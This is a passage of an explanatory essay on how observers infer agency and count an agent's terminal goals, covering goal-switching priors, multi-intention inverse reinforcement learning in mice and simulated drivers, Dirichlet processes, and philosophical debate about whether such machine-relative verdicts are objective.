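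The choice of 1/(t + 1) is an assumption about how often agents change their minds. Under this prior, an agent draws a new goal about 3.8 times on average in 66 steps, but only about 6.5 times in 1,000, because the chance shrinks with each step. A constant chance of 1% per step would give fewer than one new draw on average in 66 steps and about ten in 1,000. If agents could draw a new goal at every step, the four balloons together would account for almost any move, and the agent explanation would predict little better than random guessing. Orseau and colleagues therefore count a system that switches goals as an agent only if the switches are rare.

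One could still describe the triangle as having a single terminal goal, but that would lead to different predictions. Utility functions in the 2018 method can depend on the whole history, so "the blue balloon before step 20 and the green one afterwards" is one utility function. An agent with this goal would foresee the deadline and wouldn't set off for a balloon it couldn't reach in time, whereas an agent that switches goals doesn't see the change coming.

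### Mice in a labyrinth

Neuroscientists use models of this kind to infer what animals want. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, analyse recordings of mice that moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 places. In their model, a mouse follows one reward function at a time, and its chance of changing to another depends only on which one it follows now. They tried between one and four reward functions. For mice on restricted water, two gave the best balance between fit and complexity. They call the one that leads to the water port "thirsty" and the one that leads back to the entrance "tired". For mice with enough water, they also settled on two, "exploring" and "tired".

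Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, return to the water-restricted mice with a small neural network that can use a mouse's whole history to estimate its current goal. The fit improved with every reward function they added, though the improvement began to level off at four. They chose three, which they call water, home and exploration. They did so partly because the task contains two explicit events, drinking and going home, and a third goal could cover the rest, and partly to allow comparison with an earlier method. The inferred policy for exploration has no dominant target and is less decisive than the other two, so this goal may be mostly a label for movements that water and home don't predict.

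The same mice have two terminal goals in one analysis and three in the other, and two researchers worked on both analyses. In a different experiment, where mice chose between two water spouts, Zhu and colleagues found that two and three goals were both reasonable and picked three because it made more biological sense. They defend choosing the number by hand because it lets researchers decide how fine a distinction they are interested in. This is sensible for describing behaviour, but it means the number depends partly on the researchers' interests.

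The *Bayesian information criterion*, which Zhu and colleagues used, also depends on how one writes a goal down. It adds a penalty of half of log₂ n bits for every adjustable number in a model, where n is the number of observations. Sheng and colleagues divide the recordings into 238 pieces of 500 steps, or 119,000 steps in all. A table with a separate reward for each of four actions in each of 127 places has 508 entries. If every entry counts as an adjustable number, one more goal adds about 4,300 bits to the penalty. The goal "reach this place" takes only about 7 bits, enough to pick out one of the 127 places. An observer who counts 7 bits per goal will therefore find many more goals than one who counts 4,300.

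The number of goals found also depends on which variables the reward functions include. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that wanted only water would still have a reason to leave after drinking. In both models, rewards depend on the place and the action but not on the time since the last drink. The models therefore have to represent some changes in behavior as changes of goal, even though a single goal combined with the time since the last drink might explain them.

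Methods for finding goals that an agent holds one after another can also misclassify instrumental goals as terminal ones. Sheng and colleagues applied their model to recordings of robot arms under human control and found four "intentions" (approach, grasp, carry and idle). The person at the controls presumably approached and grasped an object in order to move it. A single reward for having the object in the right place could explain the first three phases, if the planner looks far enough ahead.

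### Letting the data choose the number

An observer can put a prior on the number of goals instead of trying several numbers and picking one. The usual choice is a *Dirichlet process*, which allows any number of groups. Suppose she sorts recordings of behaviour into groups with one reward function each. After she has placed n recordings, the next one joins an existing group of m recordings with probability m/(n + α) and starts a new group with probability α/(n + α). The *concentration parameter* α controls how readily new groups form. With α = 3, a recording she has not yet examined is about eight times (3 bits) more likely to join a group of 25 than to start its own.

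*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) proposes dividing observations into groups because a much simpler reward function can then explain each group. For example, three goals of 20 bits each are 40 bits shorter in total than a single goal of 100 bits. But if the three goals are equally likely, uncertainty about which one applies adds up to 1.6 bits per recording. If both explanations predict the moves equally well, the three-goal explanation can therefore become the longer one after 26 recordings.

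Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, tested a Dirichlet process on three simulated drivers with different tastes, one of whom liked to drive slowly and collide with other cars. From three recordings of each driver, the method found 3.1 or 3.3 groups on average, depending on the prior over rewards. This is a good result, but the simulated drivers chose their actions in the way the method assumes.

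Choi and Kim also recorded four styles of playing *Mario Bros*, three times each, and found five groups. The method split the recordings of the player who killed enemies but avoided coins between two groups. Both groups' reward functions give killing an enemy a weight of 1, but one gives collecting a coin −1 and the other −0.42. As with keys, these could be two goals or one goal with an uncertain weight. The expert player's reward function gives both enemies and coins a weight of 1 and counts as a single goal. They are therefore counting weighted sums, so a system that holds ten terminal goals together would count as having one, as long as it never changed the weights.

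The concentration parameter, α, can affect the number of goals inferred. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) tested their method on recordings from three kinds of simulated agent and found that it inferred more goals when α was higher. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, but the researchers could tell only because they knew the true rewards.

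The data can also outweigh this prior. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, used 25 recordings of aggressive driving and 25 of evasive driving in a gridworld. From 50 recordings, the Dirichlet process alone would produce an average of about nine groups with α = 3 and about 18 with α = 10. Their method started with many groups and reached the correct two within 20 rounds, and they report similar results for all values of α from 3 to 10.

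A Dirichlet process is less suitable for goals that an agent holds one after another. Zhu and colleagues note that it doesn't represent how long a goal tends to last, so it often creates redundant goals and switches rapidly between them. A version that favors staying with the current goal reduces this problem but takes much more computation.

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the true number is often unavailable, so they group recordings before inferring any rewards, which avoids having to specify it. A neural network learns which recordings resemble each other, and an algorithm looks for clusters that stay stable when its settings change. However, the clusters are based on similar behaviour, and Mone and colleagues allow a cluster to reflect a strategy as well as a task. If a person walks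 to the same store by two different routes, the recordings may form two clusters even though the person has one terminal goal. Conversely, systems that want coins and systems that want both coins and keys would form a single cluster if every key opened a chest.

### When the model of mistakes is wrong

In most of these tests, the simulated agents made the kinds of mistakes that the method assumed. Real people and animals may make other kinds, and a general theorem about mixtures suggests that this could be a serious problem for counting goals.

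*Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) considers an observer who believes her data come from several groups, each with a distribution of some standard shape, such as a bell curve. Her prior gives some weight to every possible number of groups. If the groups really have the assumed shape, the posterior concentrates on the true number as the data grow. The paper proves that if the shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number goes to zero.

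The theorem assumes that the data points are independent and that mixtures of the assumed shape can approximate the true distribution arbitrarily closely but never match it exactly. It also requires some regularity conditions, such as that similar parameters give similar shapes and that no two different mixtures give the same distribution. Bell curves satisfy these conditions.

The proof first shows that, as the data grow, the posterior concentrates on mixtures very close to the true distribution. It then shows that, for any number k, mixtures of k or fewer groups can't get closer to that distribution than some fixed distance. Their posterior probability therefore approaches zero.

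Suppose there are two real groups whose distributions are slightly lopsided. A third bell curve improves the fit by 0.01 bits per data point but carries a 30-bit penalty, so the improvement outweighs the penalty after 3,000 points. A fourth improves the fit by another 0.001 bits per point and, with the same penalty, needs 30,000. At any given time, the observer may be almost certain of the number of groups. Cai and colleagues show this pattern in two sets of gene-expression data, where the posterior settled on one number at each sample size, and that number rose as they added data. If the prior caps the number of groups, the posterior typically ends up at the cap.

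Cai and colleagues don't discuss goals, so applying their result to goals is an argument by analogy. Each goal would correspond to a group, and the planner with its error model would determine the group's shape. If real mistakes don't follow the error model, extra goals can improve the fit by reproducing those mistakes.

The coins and keys show how this could happen. Suppose a system wants only coins but picks up a fifth of the useless keys it sees out of habit, while the observer assumes an error rate of 5%. The true explanation then loses 0.2 bits per useless key compared with one that predicts the correct rate. An explanation in which the system also values keys a sixth of the time, at random, predicts that the system will take a useless key with probability 1/6 × 0.95 + 5/6 × 0.05, which is exactly 20%. After about 60 useless keys, this explanation has made up for the 12 bits that the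 second goal adds, and a few more keys make up for the bits needed to specify "a sixth". The observer then concludes that the system has a second terminal goal that comes and goes. If the habit is stronger for nearby keys than for distant ones, a third goal will eventually save more bits than it adds too.

She could try to keep the single goal by adding the habit to the planner. This gives the same predictions on the existing record as a second goal and may take about as many bits, so the choice between a habit and a goal would again depend on the language. Observing new decisions could help distinguish the two. A system that values keys should plan a route around a wall to get one, while a habit of picking up whatever is nearby wouldn't make it do that.

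The closest real case is a second experiment by Rajasekaran and colleagues. They again recorded 25 aggressive and 25 evasive drives, but this time the simulated car followed a *potential field*, a simple rule that pulls it toward its destination and pushes it away from obstacles. The method assumes an agent that plans, and this car did not plan. They expected two groups of recordings and got five, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 recordings. The two large groups matched the two driving styles. They attribute the other three to inconsistencies that the potential field produced, and they consider it an advantage that the method set these recordings aside. But an observer who counted each group as a goal would have reported five goals for a car that followed a rule. They tested only one amount of data, so the experiment can't show whether the number of groups would have kept growing with more.

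The analogy has a limit, because a maze allows only finitely many different recordings of a given length. Some finite number of goals may therefore reproduce the recordings' true frequencies exactly. The count would then stop growing, though possibly far above the correct number.

A less specific error model might reduce the problem. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, consider the usual formula for mistakes awkward and hard to justify. In one of their models, the observer first infers a person's policy directly from the data, then gives more weight to reward functions under which that policy is close to optimal, without assuming which mistakes the person makes. Each recording has its own reward function, drawn from a shared distribution, so the model describes how much the goals vary without counting them.

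An observer who only wants predictions may not need to know the number of goals. Cai and colleagues prove that the estimated distribution approaches the true one even as its number of groups grows without bound. With limited data, a wrong number can still do harm. Bighashdel and colleagues fixed the number of goals at two or five while the true number ranged from one to six, and both overestimates and underestimates made the learned behaviour worse.

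## Whether a machine-relative verdict can be objective

Two observers with different reference machines can study the same record, make no mistakes, and still disagree about whether a system is an agent or how many goals it has. Their verdicts are more than opinions, because once an observer has chosen her machine, her lists of explanations and her prior odds, only one answer is correct. But someone who asks whether a system is an agent usually wants an answer that doesn't depend on those choices. Philosophers have debated whether such answers exist for a closely related question, what makes a pattern in data real.

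### Patterns and bets

Dennett proposed in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than the data themselves, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. Describing it as black and white bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits if there are few exceptions. With enough random specks, the list becomes so long that this description saves no bits, and the picture has no bar pattern by this test.

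The same test works for the triangle in the gridworld. A mixture's log loss in bits is roughly the length of the message needed to send the moves to someone who already has the mixture. Without a mixture, each move takes two bits to send.

| Path | Move by move | With the device mixture | With the agent mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 50 bits | 26.1 bits | 54.1 bits |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 132 bits | 120.5 bits | 103.9 bits |
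| Random moves | 198 bits | 204.3 bits | 207.9 bits |

By this standard, the circle contains a rule but no balloon goal. The random path contains neither, which is a more sensible verdict than a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. The slow route contains both. The goal shortens that record more than the rule does, but the rule still saves 11.5 bits.

Dennett describes two people, Jones and Brown, who use different patterns to bet on the same series, and points out that both can get rich. Suppose a bookmaker returns four dollars for every dollar bet on the triangle's actual next move, and each bettor divides all their money among the four moves in proportion to the predicted probabilities. Over the slow route, one dollar would grow to about $2,900 with the device mixture and $280 million with the agent mixture. On the circle, the agent mixture would turn the dollar into six cents.

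For Dennett, the choice between two useful patterns is up to the observer, who may prefer one that makes more errors if it takes less work. One of his examples is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. Applying the rule to every cell predicts the computer perfectly, but a single chess move requires calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who treats the grid as a chess player can work out a likely move in her head, though she will sometimes be wrong. On this view, the 16.6-bit margin on the slow route measures how much better the goal-based explanation predicts, and there need not be any further fact about whether the triangle is really an agent.

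Two interpretations can even disagree indefinitely about important matters. In another of Dennett's examples, Brown's interpretation of a woman called Ella implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones can dismiss his failed prediction as noise, just as Brown does after wrongly predicting whether she will order steak or lobster. Dennett argues that both interpretations could remain reliable over the long run, and that no deeper fact would settle which beliefs she really has.

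The Bayesian comparison can strongly favor one interpretation even in such a tie. Suppose every disagreement moves the log odds by one bit toward whichever interpretation was right, and each is right half the time. The expected lead is zero, but after 10,000 disagreements the actual lead averages about 80 bits in one direction or the other. An observer would then be practically certain of one interpretation, and would stay certain on any machine with a translation constant below about 40 bits, although neither interpretation is better. A large margin is therefore no proof of a deeper fact when both explanations are somewhat wrong. However, this problem arises only when the tie is very close. If one interpretation gains an average of just 0.05 bits per disagreement, its expected lead after 10,000 disagreements is 500 bits, far more than chance is likely to produce.

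### The machine as a frame of reference

One could cheat Dennett's test by giving a picture a name, such as "F", and sending only the name. Dennett replies that a description has to belong to an entirely general system, and that names for all possible 900-dot pictures would have to be as long as the pictures. But a general system can still give one picture a short name, as Petersen's machine with a stored string shows. Petersen remarks that Dennett either did not notice this problem or chose not to address it.

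The reality of a pattern also depends on the machine, though less than a choice between agent and device does. Switching machines can change the saving by at most the translation constant c, because the raw record has the same length on every machine, but it can change the log odds between agent and device by up to 2c. If the gridworld priors had come from a machine, the goal's saving of 28 bits on the slow route would stay positive for any constant below 28, but its lead over the rule would be guaranteed only for constants up to 8.3.

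Petersen compares this dependence to that of velocity on a frame of reference. A passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground, but that doesn't make velocity unreal. We can always state the frame, but we usually don't need to because we nearly always mean the ground. In the same way, people can usually leave their reference machine unstated because human brains are built alike. Petersen adds that a pattern depends on how an observer's mind works but not on what she thinks, so she can still be mistaken about it. Similarly, what is visible depends on the kind of eye but not on anyone's opinion.

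The analogy with speed holds up to a point. For someone standing by the road, a car going 50 km/h is faster than one going 30. Seen from a truck going 60 in the same direction, the first car falls behind at 10 km/h and the second at 30, so the order reverses, but the difference is still 20. The Bayes factor between two single explanations is like that difference, because it is the same on every machine, while the verdict between agent and device is like the order, which can change.

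But converting a velocity takes only one number, the speed of the truck. The translation constant gives a range for the verdict on another machine, so an observer who wants the verdict itself generally has to recalculate it.

The appeal to similar observers works best for patterns that save an enormous number of bits. Petersen expects members of a species to agree about ordinary objects such as cats and tables because these are "hugely compressible". Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, take Petersen to conclude that a small enough machine makes any bias negligible. That may be true for a photograph of a cat, but even a machine with a small table of rules could have a bias larger than the gridworld margins. Agreement among people could also come from a shared bias. If they all find goals easy to think about and long lists of numbers hard, they will tend to agree about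 what counts as an agent, and an observer with a different kind of mind could disagree without making a mistake.

Orseau and colleagues claim only a relative verdict. Their paper is subtitled "A Relative Definition of Agency", and they call the result a "subjective probability" from the point of view of a mechanical observer. They say that the question depends on what the observer already knows and on how efficiently she can apply each kind of explanation. This position is consistent, and everyone can still agree that with these four goals, these 24 contexts and even prior odds, the slow route favors an agent by 16.6 bits. An observer who rejects the prior can check and accept that statement without accepting that the triangle is an agent.

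### The cost of the interpretation

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse thinks that Dennett's test leaves out the complexity of the interpretation. Researchers often have to interpret a system before they have any data to compress, and they can read a pattern into it in the process. The Santa Fe Institute's 2021 summary of the argument gives the example of a dead salmon whose MRI scan contained a signal that correlated with taking another's perspective. Millhouse argues that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

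*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* uses the same idea to decide what a physical system computes. An interpretation consists of two functions, one that translates the system's physical states into states of an abstract machine and one that translates the machine's inputs into interventions on the system. The interpretation must also be right about what would have happened with other inputs. The criterion ranks rival interpretations by Kolmogorov complexity.

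Suppose someone claims that a pebble plays chess and supports this with a list that assigns a move to each place the pebble has been. Picking one of about 35 legal moves takes 5.1 bits, so a list for forty moves takes about 205 bits. Writing down the moves without mentioning the pebble takes just as many, so the pebble contributes nothing. For a real chess computer, one fixed rule for reading its screen works for every game.

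The pebble's interpretation need not grow forever, though. Its defender could push the pebble to a different place for each move by the opponent, then run a chess program that calculates a reply from the pebble's position. If that program takes 16,000 bits, the interpretation never needs to be much longer than that, but the defender's program is choosing the moves.

Counting the complexity of this translation fills a gap in the comparison of agents and devices, which starts from a record in which somebody has already chosen the inputs and outputs. The translation is trivial in the gridworld, but with brain scans or the activations of a neural network, it could contain most of the goal. An observer who left it out of the total would then credit the system with a pattern that she had supplied herself.

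The comparison still depends on the reference machine, because Kolmogorov complexity does. The paper's abstract says it distinguishes interpretations "objectively", which is right only when they differ by a wide margin. If the rule for reading the chess computer's screen takes 100 bits, its interpretation beats the pebble's by 15,900 bits, and changing machines can't reverse the ranking if the translation constant is below 7,950 bits. For a difference of 20 bits, the constant must be below ten.

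### Are all patterns real?

In *Is any pattern nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that no criterion can separate real patterns from unreal ones. One can write any series of numbers as the sum of any pattern of the same length and a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, separate measurements of sea level into several patterns. They attribute the bulge at the equator to the earth's rotation, and a difference of about 150 metres between the seas around Iceland and Sri Lanka to uneven gravity. Tides, currents and winds account for smaller differences, such as the 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. For a researcher studying one of these patterns, the others are part of the noise.

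McAllister requires that a criterion for real patterns not assume which structures the world contains or depend on investigators' choices, such as a maximum noise level of 10%. On McAllister's account, prediction fails this requirement because a pattern that predicts badly is still present in the new data, only with more noise, so calling it unreal would require an arbitrary threshold. Compression fails because the best description of a dataset also depends on whatever else affected the data. The same cause can produce a pattern that compresses one dataset best but compresses another less well than a spurious pattern does.

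Something similar can happen to the triangle. Suppose the observer adds 36 goals that predict its moves badly, making 40 with equal weights. The triangle sets off for the blue balloon down a long, straight corridor. After ten steps, the agent mixture's log loss is log₂ 11 + log₂ 40, or 8.8 bits. The device mixture's log loss is 8.2 bits, because "keep going" predicts the moves just as well. The verdict is therefore "device" by a narrow margin. If the triangle took the slow route to the same balloon, the agent mixture would still be ahead by 13.3 bits with those 40 goals.

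Suñé and Martínez work on a different problem, which is how to exclude patterns that one can ignore without losing information about the data. They use *conditional* Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs one string when given another as input. Excluding redundant patterns wouldn't by itself decide between an agent and a device that copies its planner, because each makes the other redundant. The observer would need some further reason to keep one.

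McAllister concludes that all patterns are real, citing cases in which noise turned out to be informative. For example, astronomers studying starlight ignored the lines that ozone in the earth's atmosphere left in their spectra, but R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to study twentieth-century ozone levels. Millhouse co-edited the book containing McAllister's chapter but still expects information theory to help identify which patterns the world contains, according to an interview in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026).

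McAllister's argument doesn't quite support his view, which implies that "it wants the magenta balloon, with a lot of noise" describes the circling triangle as truly as "it always turns the same way". Dennett's comparison adds the length of the pattern to the length of the remainder and checks the total against the raw data, so it needs no noise threshold. For the circling triangle, the balloon goals make this total longer than the raw data, and anyone who bet on them would lose money.

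McAllister is right, though, that good compression does not identify a cause. "Device" is the correct verdict on which class of explanations better predicted the ten steps in the corridor, but a goal may still have produced them.

### Choices that come before the machine

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every part of the concept of an agent is relative to a *reference frame*. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. To apply each of these four conditions, an observer has to make a commitment that the system's behaviour does not settle. Abel and colleagues call the four commitments together a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and a proof for later.

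The boundary around a person with a stick, for example, could include the stick or leave it out. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive only if a change in output counts as adapting even when the rule stays the same.

Abel and colleagues mention Occam's razor as one way to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, so a reference machine would be part of the commitment about goals. Orseau and colleagues settle the boundary by assuming a clearly identified system. Adaptation does not affect their verdicts, because their devices also respond to inputs.

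Moving the boundary can change a verdict far more than switching machines. Suppose the lamp that is on 70% of the time, which looks exactly like an agent with a 30% error rate, is switched by a random signal inside it. If the observer redraws the boundary so that the signal counts as an outside input, the device "on when the signal is high" predicts every step perfectly, while the agent still loses 0.88 bits per step. After a thousand steps the device leads by about 880 bits, and its lead keeps growing unless the observer also lists the contrived goal of matching the signal. No translation constant limits this shift, because the new boundary changes the record.

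Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that different frames give different answers. An observer can still have a reason to prefer one frame. For instance, an engineer who can replace the source of the lamp's signal has good reason to treat the signal as an input. Abel and colleagues also ask how to choose a frame and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle.

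### Tests without a simplicity prior

An observer could avoid the reference machine by using one of several tests for agency that don't measure description lengths. But each of these tests requires some other choice, and the invariance theorem doesn't limit how much that choice can affect the verdict.

The consistency check in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* doesn't require the attributed beliefs to be true, so a system can pass even if those beliefs describe a world quite unlike its own. The observer chooses the decision problem that the system is supposedly solving, and which physical states count as internal states, inputs and outputs. The paper presents its formal notions of system, belief and goal as commitments, and suggests that the alternatives would lead to other notions of an agent.

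McGregor and colleagues show that every system, including those that don't behave deterministically, has at least one reading in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. Observers will therefore agree that a system has such a reading, but only because every system does. To learn anything from these readings, an observer has to choose among them.

McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on memory and other resources could help to rank the readings, but the observer would then have to choose which agents to compare. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, a driver has to take the second of many identical exits but can't remember whether any have gone by. The driver's best strategy is to turn off at each exit with probability 1/2, which works on a quarter of trips. A driver who can count exits succeeds every time. A driver who turns off at random is therefore optimal among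 drivers who can't remember, but incompetent if the observer also includes drivers who can count.

Kenton and colleagues look for agents in a causal model, which shows what each variable influences. Abel and colleagues quote them acknowledging that the result is relative to the choice of variables. According to *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Kenton and colleagues' definition also depends on how the system came to exist. A model of a thermostat that includes its designers could show that they would have wired it differently if the heater had cooled the room, whereas a model that starts after installation contains only a fixed rule.

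To use maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, the observer has to choose which goals to consider and which variables they can refer to. With only the four balloon goals, the circling triangle would probably score close to zero. If the list also included the goal of running in that circle, the triangle would get the maximum score, 34.7 nats for 25 moves. The observer could subtract the goal's description length from the score, much as Kosoy's measure does, but she would again need a reference machine.
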